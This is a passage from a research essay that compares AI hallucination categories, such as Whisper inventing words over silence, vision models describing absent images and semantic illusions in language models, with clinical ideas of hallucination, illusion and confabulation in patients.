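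"Three heads" understates the fault. The researchers retrained the three heads with the same numbers in each of the decoder's 32 layers, which makes 96 heads out of 640. Nothing in the design links head 1 in one layer to head 1 in the next, so the numbering is an arbitrary way to group them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, instead adjusted the encoder's internal signals while the model was running, and the rate at which large-v3 invented text on non-speech clips fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. Both experiments show where a change can reduce the errors, which may not be where the errors begin.

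A model that invents fewer words may also miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that a Malaysian group had trained partly on non-speech sound. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But when someone said one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it transcribed the phrase only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It had learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on English audiobook recordings, which would probably not reveal this problem.

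As a remedy, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 on noise with an empty transcript and on synthetic voices saying phrases such as "thank you for watching" with the correct transcript. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases, adding them reduced invented text on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recovery of the phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%, and its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

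### Newer recognisers

Recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent words. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people check the output of seven recognisers, including Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet, on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented words, at rates from 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent systems, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of the noise files in a test.

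Some of the newest recognisers use a full large language model as the decoder, but this doesn't seem to make them more prone to inventing words. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. When they blanked out parts of recordings, Whisper often got stuck repeating a phrase, while some of the recognisers with a full language model inserted 38 times fewer words. The repetition returned in models that compress the sound heavily before passing it to the decoder. The errors seem to depend on how much of the sound reaches the decoder, as well as how strongly the decoder is biased towards certain words.

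### Voices that people expect to hear

People can also hear things because they expect them. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (2017), Powers, Mathys and Corlett taught people to associate a visual pattern with a tone. Some then reported hearing the tone when the pattern appeared without it, and people who hear voices in daily life were more likely to do so.

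A common explanation is that the brain combines what it expects with what the senses report and weights each by how reliable it seems. In the simplest version:

perceived = *w* × expected + (1 − *w*) × sensed

Suppose someone expects a tone with a loudness of 10 but the room is silent, so the sensed loudness is 0. If *w* is 0.1, the perceived loudness is 1, which might be too faint to notice. If *w* is 0.8, the perceived loudness is 8, and the person hears a tone. On this account, clinical hallucinations occur when the brain gives expectations too much weight.

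*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the voices that patients hear with the words that Whisper transcribes but nobody spoke. Both are more common when the signal is weak. Among adults with impaired hearing, the odds of hearing things that are not there rise by a factor of 1.02 for each decibel of hearing loss, so a loss of 30 decibels would make them about 1.8 times as high. Both also tend to be repetitive and are sometimes in an unexpected language.

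De Boer and colleagues also point out that hallucinated voices and Whisper's inventions are both often threatening, but this similarity is weaker. The 38% of inventions that Koenecke and colleagues judged harmful included made-up names and phrases thanking viewers. When the audio is only noise, Whisper's most common invention is "thank you". The voices patients hear often reflect their own concerns, while Whisper's phrases seem to reflect the endings of videos.

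De Boer and colleagues stress that the mechanisms are different. Their account of patients' voices involves loops between brain regions and a failure to recognise one's own inner speech. Whisper calculates which text is likely to go with a sound, and it has no separate setting for how much weight to give its expectations. On the account above, a listener who hears a voice in silence has given too little weight to good evidence that nobody is speaking. Whisper may instead never have learned that silence means nobody is speaking. The success of retraining with empty transcripts fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

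### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make a similar error when the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, but supplied no images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models tested without relevant images.

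Asadi and colleagues call the description of an absent image a mirage, and define hallucination as adding unsupported details to an otherwise real task. In clinical terms, these names are nearly reversed. Describing an absent image resembles a clinical hallucination, and a desert mirage is closer to an illusion because it comes from real light.

A mirage in their sense can also be a correct answer. On six standard tests, leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers removed the images, because the questions contained so many clues. The label therefore describes where an answer came from, not whether it is true, much as a clinical hallucination is defined by the absence of a stimulus.

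Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it, and show that the gap in their average training loss is

*I*(answer; image | question),

the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs 0.47 bits per question. If the answer is "yes" 99% of the time, it costs only 0.08 bits, so training gives the model little reason to look. Ordinary training data also contain no missing images, so nothing penalises a model for answering without one.

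To fix this, Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match questions with the right images. Then they showed the models each question with its own image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained them to decline in the last three cases. Across ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that received a confident answer fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Training the models to refuse in general, without these images, did not have the same effect. As with Whisper, the fix also caused errors on real inputs. Across four training runs, one model wrongly declined 3.5–25.0% of valid images.

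Even this narrow category may contain two mechanisms. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Mirage Probes*, 2026) suggest that a model sometimes builds something like a false image internally and sometimes just answers from the wording of the question. Only the first would be much like a clinical hallucination. In two models, they found internal signals that distinguished answers resembling those given without an image from other answers. The signals were clearest on radiology questions, where the wording usually helps least. They did not intervene on the signals, so the two mechanisms are still a hypothesis.

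### Inventing and mishearing

Speech recognisers also mistake spoken words for other words, as in Barański and colleagues' example of "the sky" transcribed as "this guy". This is a counterpart to an illusion because the words were really there. The four tests can therefore be applied to the fairly exact question of whether inventing words differs from misrecognising them.

People can tell hallucinations from ordinary mishearings. In the *HALAS* study, annotators marked text with no phonetic link to the recording and left mishearings unmarked. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.87), even though the recordings were difficult and there were many other errors. But not all researchers define hallucination this way. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) counts a recogniser as hallucinating if it translates speech, obeys a spoken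 command or deletes most of what someone said, although a deletion is almost the reverse of a clinical hallucination.

An engineer who knows that an error is an invention can also often guess its wording, though the label's definition doesn't mention wording. In *HALAS*, each recogniser's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total on average, and 13 phrases were among the inventions of all seven recognisers.

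On causes, two results together come close to a double dissociation.

| Change | Inventions or inserted words | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads (Wang and colleagues) | Noise clips with output: 99.97% to 15.51% | Word error rate on clear speech: 2.12% to 2.19% |
| Moving from Whisper medium to large-v3 (Ginjala and colleagues) | Inserted words: 1.53% to 9.62% | Substituted words: 9.99% to 8.32% |

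The second row comes from 511 recordings of speakers with Indian accents. The larger model substituted wrong words for spoken ones less often, but added far more words that nobody had said. This is weaker evidence than the first row because it compares two whole models rather than testing one targeted change, and because most of the added words were repetitions or small grammatical words. Still, the results make it unlikely that inventing is just a severe form of mishearing, though they don't show whether all inventions share one mechanism.

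The remedies differ too. Barański and colleagues mixed speech with long stretches of noise, then used a separate program to remove everything except voices before running Whisper. The word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. (It can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) Removing the noise between sentences would not help Whisper transcribe "the sky" correctly.

Inventing words over silence is a useful category of error for speech recognisers, and a similar category seems to work for missing images. It applies much less to models that read only text. The nearest equivalent is when a user asks for a summary of an attached letter but forgets to attach it. If the model summarises the letter anyway, it is describing an input that does not exist. Checking for an attachment would prevent this error, and training the model on requests with missing attachments might also help. But when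 a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, no input is missing and the model is not describing anything in the prompt, so checking for an attachment would not prevent the error. De Boer and colleagues prefer to call such errors confabulations.

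## The Moses question: errors that disappear when the question is reworded

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Language models make errors that look similar. A model gets a question wrong, then gets it right when the question is reworded. Some researchers call these errors semantic illusions, and want to separate them from errors about facts that the model never learned. The distinction would matter to developers, who have to supply a fact the model lacks but may only need to change the prompt if the model has stored it.

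### People who know that it was Noah

In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson gave people four questions of this type and warned them that some questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, although they had the relevant knowledge. When they had to judge a statement that began with the wrong name ("Moses took two animals..."), the rate fell to 26.5%. When the name was Nixon, the error disappeared.

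Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people answer faulty questions only out of politeness or carelessness. They let participants respond "This question can't be answered in this form." Afterwards they asked the 200 online participants plain questions about the same facts, such as which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the ark. When participants answered the plain question correctly, they had still fallen for the faulty version 52% of the time. In another experiment, some participants gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They made this error on an average of 8.05 of 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.58 for participants with no money at stake.

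A common explanation, partial matching, is that people compare only parts of a question with what they remember. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so the match is good enough. In the two-step version described in *The Moses illusion*, people first do a rough check of the question and inspect it closely only if something seems off. The rough check catches "Nixon" but not "Moses".

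The Moses illusion differs from a sensory illusion. Someone who mistakes a chair for a crouching person has misperceived the chair, but someone who answers "two" has usually read the name Moses correctly. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, researchers asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. They usually accepted the question, and not because they had misperceived the name. The mistake must come later, when they compare the meaning of the question with what they know. Sensory illusions can also persist after the person learns the truth. Two lines may still look unequal after someone has measured them, whereas pointing out the word "Moses" usually ends the Moses illusion.

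For *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT and another model, Vicuna, trick questions of this kind, such as in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, and told the models to answer "wrong" if a question contained an error. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reports that earlier models made humanlike mistakes on trick questions but GPT-4 did not.

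However, "semantic illusion" has a newer sense for language models, which covers wrong answers to questions that contain no trick. These errors can disappear when the question is reworded, whereas any rewording that kept the meaning of the Moses question would still wrongly name Moses. The only similarity is that the person or model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it.

### Sorting wrong answers by asking again

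*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as a confident wrong answer, and counts an answer as confident if it doesn't express uncertainty. It then divides hallucinations by whether the right answer ever appears when the same question is asked under many other conditions (a re-elicitation test).

Let *c*₀ be the original prompt, *V* the set of other conditions, and *r*(*c*) the model's reply under condition *c*. Every reply is correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a wrong answer with no such expression. If *r*(*c*₀) is correct, there is nothing to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, where *c* can be *c*₀ or anything in *V*:

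- Semantic illusion: *r*(*c*) is correct for at least one *c*.
- Expressed uncertainty: *r*(*c*) is never correct, but expresses uncertainty for at least one *c*.
- Confabulation: *r*(*c*) is wrong and expresses no uncertainty for every *c*.

In this invented example, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and then asks again in 30 other ways.

| First answer | Later answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
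| Sydney | Sydney 29 times, Canberra once | Semantic illusion |
| Sydney | Sydney 29 times, "I don't know" once | Expressed uncertainty |
| Sydney | Sydney 20 times, Melbourne 10 times | Confabulation |

The label can therefore depend on a single reply. The third row is a confabulation even though the answers vary, because none of them is right. Kim and colleagues chose the word because they suspect that the model lacks the fact or can't retrieve it, as a confabulating patient lacks a memory. Other researchers use "confabulation" for answers that change at random.

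Kim and colleagues used a language model to help write 30 paraphrases of each question, then combined them with several instructions and five decoding settings. In one setting, the model being tested always picked the most probable token. In the other four, it sampled at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7, with one of two limits on how many unlikely tokens it could sample from. The first labelling scheme used three instructions that asked for only the answer, giving 450 combinations per question. The second added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, giving 600.

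A paraphrase that hinted at the answer would spoil the test. To check for this, Kim and colleagues measured how much each paraphrase *v* changed the probability that the model gave to the right answer *A*, compared with the original question *Q*:

Δ*I* = log *P*(*A* | *v*) − log *P*(*A* | *Q*)

The changes centred near zero for semantic illusions and confabulations alike, so the paraphrases don't seem to have given the answers away.

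The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Two small, open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered them without any documents, so every answer had to come from stored knowledge.

### What the labels predicted

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and gave the methods only the original questions. The table shows the labels based on ten paraphrases, and the results for methods that estimate the model's uncertainty.

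| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of wrong answers, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" labels | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

More than three-fifths of the wrong answers became right under at least one of the tested conditions. The 14 methods also corrected these errors, called semantic illusions, far more often than they corrected confabulations. Semantic illusions are defined only by the tested conditions, not by the methods, so the category predicted a result that its definition didn't guarantee.

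Adding one instruction removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. This could encourage developers, because it suggests that a model will often indicate that it lacks an answer if the prompt allows it to. But it also makes the label less useful, because two teams could use the same model, questions and paraphrases and report confabulation rates of 36% and 4% if only one of them allowed "I don't know".

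The label also applies to the question, not to any one reply. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" to the original question without a sign of doubt, but replies "I don't know" under just one of the other conditions. Kim and colleagues would call this expressed uncertainty, not hallucination, although the person who asked the original question saw only a confident error.

Kim and colleagues also found that the uncertainty-based detectors missed a smaller share of cases of expressed uncertainty (22.9% under the first scheme and 30.8% under the second) than of either kind of hallucination. They count this against the detectors because their definition of hallucination excludes expressed uncertainty. But under the original wording, the model may have given confident wrong answers to many of these questions, and a detector that flagged those answers would have been right.

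The two kinds of hallucination differed less in how often they were detected than in how often they were corrected. Under the first scheme, the uncertainty-based methods missed 34.2% of confabulations and 35.6% of semantic illusions. Under the second, they missed 50.4% and 35.9%. This second gap is weak evidence of a difference, because miss rates varied widely between methods (the standard deviations were 33.5 and 24.9 percentage points) and few confabulations remained. The uncertainty-based methods that used signals from inside the model were best at detecting confabulations, and those that relied only on doubt expressed in the written answer were worst.

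### How other researchers use the word

To find out whether other researchers make these distinctions, Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models. All had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at one of five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% included any factual error, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, and most of these (11% of the 91) had not first tried rewording the question.

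Some of the audit's classifications are questionable. It lists *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error as hallucination, although Bang and colleagues wrote it partly to object to that definition.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper, before telling them about the new labels. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked which features matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but misapplies it. No more than half chose sensitivity to the prompt. The respondents therefore mostly support the distinction Kim and colleagues want to make, but agree less on the feature used to measure it. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

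### One scale of difficulty could produce both labels

The correction rates suggest that semantic illusions and confabulations have different causes, but the same rates could also arise if all the errors had one cause and some were harder to correct than others.

Suppose a model has a fixed chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The table shows how often the model would then give the right answer at least once, which is the only requirement for a semantic illusion.

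| Chance of a right answer per attempt | At least one in 10 attempts | At least one in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

If equal numbers of the three kinds of question were labelled after ten attempts, one further attempt would succeed on about 14% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. The labels would predict which errors are correctable, although the questions differ only in difficulty. These figures only illustrate the problem, because they assume that attempts are independent, and a real model tends to repeat itself.

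The table also shows that labels depend on the number of attempts. A question with a 5% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt is more likely than not to be labelled a confabulation after ten attempts, and very likely to be labelled a semantic illusion after thirty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because further conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse. In their data, the share of confabulations relabelled in this way levelled off at 18% to 24%. Labels based on about ten paraphrases also agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. However, the ten came from the same 30, so agreement was bound to rise as the smaller set grew. A different set of conditions could produce different labels.

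If any second attempt corrects some semantic illusions, the 30% figure needs a baseline, and Kim and colleagues provide something close to one. For the median semantic illusion, 17% of the variants produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A plain rewording would therefore correct a typical semantic illusion about one time in six or eight, but by definition it would never correct a confabulation. This difference alone could account for about half of the gap between 30% and 4%.

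The real share may be larger. The success rate of one random rewording across all semantic illusions depends on the mean, which would be well above the median if the model usually answered some of these questions correctly. The 30% also covers only the errors that a method had detected, and a method that relies on inconsistent answers will tend to detect the questions on which a second attempt is most likely to succeed. The fairest comparison would be to reword those same questions once and count how many answers became correct.

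Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is circular. A confabulation is by definition an error that survives rewording, so prompt-based methods could be expected not to correct it. They reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't paraphrase, such as those that change how the model chooses tokens or that use its internal signals. This shows that no information leaked from the labels to the methods, but the errors could still differ only in how difficult the questions are. If 450 attempts at a question have failed, the next is likely to fail too, whatever form it takes.

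A zone of rarity, Kendell and Jablensky's term for a scarcity of cases between two categories, would be better evidence for two kinds of error. If facts the model lacks were clearly separate from facts it has but fails to use, one might expect many questions that it never gets right, many that it usually gets right, and few in between. But half of the semantic illusions had success rates at or below 13% or 17%, which puts them close to the confabulations. They don't look like questions that the model usually answers correctly but got wrong because of one unlucky wording.

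### Errors despite reliable knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had already drawn a similar distinction without clinical terms. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models each question six times with a neutral prompt. They treated a model as ignorant of the answer if it never answered correctly and as knowing it if it did so all six times, and they left out questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

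They then changed the prompt for the questions that a model had answered correctly every time. The mildest change added an instruction to be factual and precise, along with one worked example. The harshest put three wrong answers to other questions before the real question. Depending on the change, the models got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong. Llama, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

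This is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers produced the errors by changing the prompt. It also more closely resembles the Moses illusion, in which a particular wording misleads people who reliably know about Noah. The typical semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' study involves a question that the model gets right only 15% of the time. The model would almost never answer such a question correctly six times in a row, so Simhi and colleagues would leave it out or class it as ignorance. Both teams describe their division as one between missing and unused knowledge, but they draw it at very different points.

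Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by asking models for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1% to 3% of those they made because they didn't know it. The size of this gap is partly due to the study's design, which left out the middle cases and so guaranteed that the two groups were far apart. Still, the result supports treating errors caused by a bad prompt as a category with its own remedy.

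### Why supplying facts helps less than it should

If confabulations come from missing facts, supplying facts should help with them more than with semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues found the opposite. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, much more than other methods did, but they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods may often have failed to supply the fact the model lacked. One method passes evidence from a large language model to a smaller one, which can't help if the large model lacks the fact too. Facts that are rare in training data are probably also harder to find in documents. If so, missing knowledge could still be the cause.

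Part of the difference may again come from the second attempt, since adding a document changes the prompt as well as supplying information. Either can correct a semantic illusion, but a confabulation has already persisted through many changes of prompt, so only the information can help. Some confabulations may also be mistakes in the answer key. In those cases, no prompt will produce an answer that counts as correct, and accurate documents won't help.

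Researchers could narrow this down by putting a sentence containing the right answer into the prompt for both kinds of error. If the model then answered nearly all the questions correctly, the 20% would reflect poor documents. If many confabulations remained, missing knowledge could not fully explain them.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

Many confabulations may concern facts that the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's eight replies to either task were right. They then removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, one can ask where the band Oasis played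 its first gig or, in the other direction, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as known only if the model answered all four questions reliably.

Gemma 3 12B, one of the two models that Kim and colleagues used, had not stored 35% of the facts. It had stored another 33% but could not reliably answer questions about them, even when it reasoned step by step first. So by this measure, about half of the facts that it failed on were in its parameters. The measure is strict about what counts as known, because failing in one direction is enough to exclude a fact, and the passage may sometimes have helped the model guess. But the result shows that a model can fail under ordinary questioning and succeed when given the text in which it probably learned the fact. Kim and colleagues would not try such a passage, because it adds context to the question. If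 the model could recall a fact only with the passage, and every paraphrase failed, they would therefore classify the error as a confabulation. Their description of the knowledge behind a confabulation as absent or inaccessible allows for this, but absent knowledge and inaccessible knowledge need different remedies. *Inside-Out* (2025) also reports evidence from inside models that they sometimes hold answers which they almost never produce, even in repeated sampling.

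Missing facts explain an even smaller share of errors in larger models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning. These facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so the share stored must be lower for obscure or private information. Still, the balance between missing and unused knowledge may differ considerably between a leading model and the two small ones Kim and colleagues studied.

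Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions. In 104 statistical tests across 13 models, they found no significant difference in overall success. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording corrects more than three-fifths of wrong answers, because rewording can change many individual answers without making the model more accurate on average. Kim and colleagues reworded only questions that the model had first got wrong. If they had also reworded the questions it first got right, some of those answers would presumably have become wrong.

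Reasoning before answering seems to help more. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning lets models recall simple facts they effectively could not recall otherwise, even though such questions don't require working through steps. Calderon and colleagues report that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. The category of facts "stored but not directly recalled" fits the idea of unused knowledge more closely than "semantic illusion" does, because the researchers tested for storage separately from recall.

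Kim and colleagues' instructions all asked for a short answer, and one ruled out an explanation. Letting the models reason first would probably have turned some confabulations into semantic illusions. The effect might be modest for models like Gemma, which aren't specially trained to reason. When Calderon and colleagues asked the Gemma models to think step by step, most of them became more likely to produce at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that further training on recall helps. Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that a false statement in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely.

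### Using the labels without an answer key

Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers try other wordings before adding outside knowledge. This is sensible when testing a model on questions with known answers, because rewording takes less work and may show that the outside knowledge is unnecessary.

The label "semantic illusion" is harder to use outside a test, because it depends on recognising the right answer when it appears, and someone who could do that would not need to ask the model. Suppose a user asks a question in 30 ways and gets the correct answer, "Canberra", four times, which is close to the median rate for Llama. Taking the most common answer would work only if the other 26 replies were scattered among many cities. If most of them were "Sydney", the user would become more confident in the wrong answer.

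## What studies of confabulating patients found

Like Kim and colleagues, de Boer and colleagues compare confabulating models to patients who lack a memory, and describe patients' confabulations as false memories that fill gaps. But researchers have argued for decades about whether patients invent things to fill gaps. One group has good evidence that some patients instead have old memories come to mind and can't tell that those memories no longer apply.

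### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Korsakoff described confabulation in the late nineteenth century, in alcoholic patients with amnesia. Doctors now see its most striking form mainly after head injuries, brain inflammation and ruptured aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery, which joins the two arteries supplying the front of the brain. One morning, a 58-year-old woman with a ruptured aneurysm packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, believing she had to go and feed her little boy, although all her children were adults.

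In 1972, Berlyne defined confabulation in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* as a falsified memory in someone who is fully conscious and whose amnesia has a physical cause. Berlyne separated momentary confabulations, which are answers to questions and consist of true memories moved to the wrong time, from fantastic ones, which are grandiose and wide-ranging. In 1987, Michael Kopelman proposed dividing confabulations into provoked ones, which are responses to a question or memory test, and spontaneous ones, which occur without a prompt.

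Kopelman observed provoked confabulation in healthy people too. According to Psychiatric Times, his explanation is that remembering always involves some reconstruction, which goes wrong when the memory is weak, for example after a long delay. An amnesic patient's wrong answer in a memory test may therefore be an ordinary error, made after a much shorter delay than in other people.

Some researchers thought spontaneous confabulation was just a severe form of the provoked kind. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested this on 16 patients with severe amnesia. They counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had acted on a false memory, for example by packing a suitcase for a trip to give a speech to parliament, rather than just talking about the speech. To measure provoked confabulation, they had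 patients learn a list of words and counted how many words each patient "recalled" that were not on the list. Healthy people produce about one. The table shows four of the patients.

| Patient | Wrong words | False stories in conversation | Acted on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 58, ruptured aneurysm | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Man, 45, motorcycle accident | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Woman, 53, ruptured aneurysm and stroke | 11 | Only when questioned | No |
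| Woman, 42, hit by a car | 37 | No | No |

The 58-year-old woman had the most severe spontaneous confabulation in the study but never added a wrong word to the list. The 42-year-old added 37 wrong words but never confabulated in conversation. This double dissociation makes it unlikely that one kind of confabulation is a stronger version of the other. As a group, the six spontaneous confabulators produced no more wrong words than the other patients.

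The 53-year-old woman is harder to classify. When staff asked about her plans for the day, she described unrealistic activities but never tried to carry them out, and it was unclear whether she believed what she said. Her stories seem quite different from wrong words on a list, although both count as provoked confabulation. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) measured the two separately in 29 amnesic patients. Patients who added many wrong words to a list did not give noticeably more false answers to questions (the correlation was 0.22). Nahum and colleagues concluded that the term "provoked confabulation" is of little use for identifying a mechanism.

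### Questions about Princess Lolita

The psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer suggested in the early 1900s that patients invent answers to hide their embarrassment at forgetting, and the DSM's fourth edition included gap-filling in its description of confabulation. Arnold Pick, another early writer, thought that patients might fill gaps without any motive, much as the brain fills in the blind spot in each eye. Pick's account suits language models better because it doesn't require a program to feel embarrassed.

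Schnider and colleagues describe a test of gap-filling from 1977. Researchers asked patients very hard questions, then repeated the ones they had been unable to answer, pretending that the patient had already given an answer and nobody had written it down. The patients who confabulated more in general were no more likely to come up with an answer.

That test required questions whose answers the patients really didn't know, so Schnider and colleagues asked about things that don't exist. Their questionnaire mixed 15 ordinary questions, such as who Prince Charles was, with 15 fake ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, amnesic patients without spontaneous confabulation answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. These differences were not statistically significant, and patients who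 answered more fake questions did not add significantly more wrong words to the list.

However, only five spontaneous confabulators took this test. Two answered none of the fake questions, one answered just one, and two answered about half. This sample is too small to rule out that some confabulators have a strong tendency to fill gaps.

Nahum and colleagues used similar questions and were more favourable to the idea. They also gave patients a questionnaire about their own lives, their present situation and general knowledge. Patients who answered more fake questions gave more false answers on it, with a correlation of 0.69. But the result depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both tests. He claimed to be a spy and said that a helicopter of armed soldiers had landed in his garden to kill him. When the correlation is recalculated without him from the published scores of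 the 15 patients who took both tests, it falls to about 0.30. Eleven of the 15 answered none of the fake questions.

The questionnaire also included questions to which the right answer is "I don't know". A question about what the patient ate on a particular Tuesday ten years ago would be an example. Patients invented answers to these extremely rarely, though they should have done so often if they generally filled gaps. Among the exceptions is a patient described in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, who gave a raised number of false answers to questions of this kind about personal events.

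Gap-filling may fairly describe some patients, but it fails as a general explanation because some confabulating patients don't seem to have a memory gap. Schnider and colleagues showed patients a long series of pictures and asked which ones had appeared before. Several of the amnesic patients, including some spontaneous confabulators, scored in the normal range. An average of 20 other pictures separated one appearance of a picture from the next, far too many to hold in short-term memory. These patients had therefore stored the pictures, and their false memories needed another explanation.

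### Memories that nobody checks

Several researchers think that a cue can bring up the wrong memory in anyone, and that patients confabulate because they then fail to reject it. Nahum and colleagues cite two experiments in favour of this account. In one, confabulating patients gave more wrong details when asked for personal experiences and historical events connected with a cue word. In the other, they made more mistakes when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories.

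Nahum and colleagues' results also give it some support. Their patients took a two-part test whose second part requires switching between two sequences. Patients who slowed down most on the second part gave the most false answers to questions, and this measure explained 70% of the variation between patients. But the man with the spy stories was extremely slow on the second part, taking 405 seconds, so he may be responsible for much of this correlation too. Schnider (2003) makes the more basic objection that these accounts don't specify how the brain would decide whether a memory is correct.

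Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued that confabulating patients lose track of the source of a memory, including whether they did something or only imagined doing it. A person who remembers planning a phone call might believe they made it. But in a study published in 1997, a confabulating patient did no worse on tests of source memory than patients who didn't confabulate. Schnider adds that people without amnesia can have poor source memory and not confabulate.

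Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, argue that most confabulating patients mistake a habit, or something that happened many times, for one particular event. The resulting stories usually sound quite normal. In the studies they review, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. A patient known as MG told a radiologist that he had brought a friend to the hospital, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

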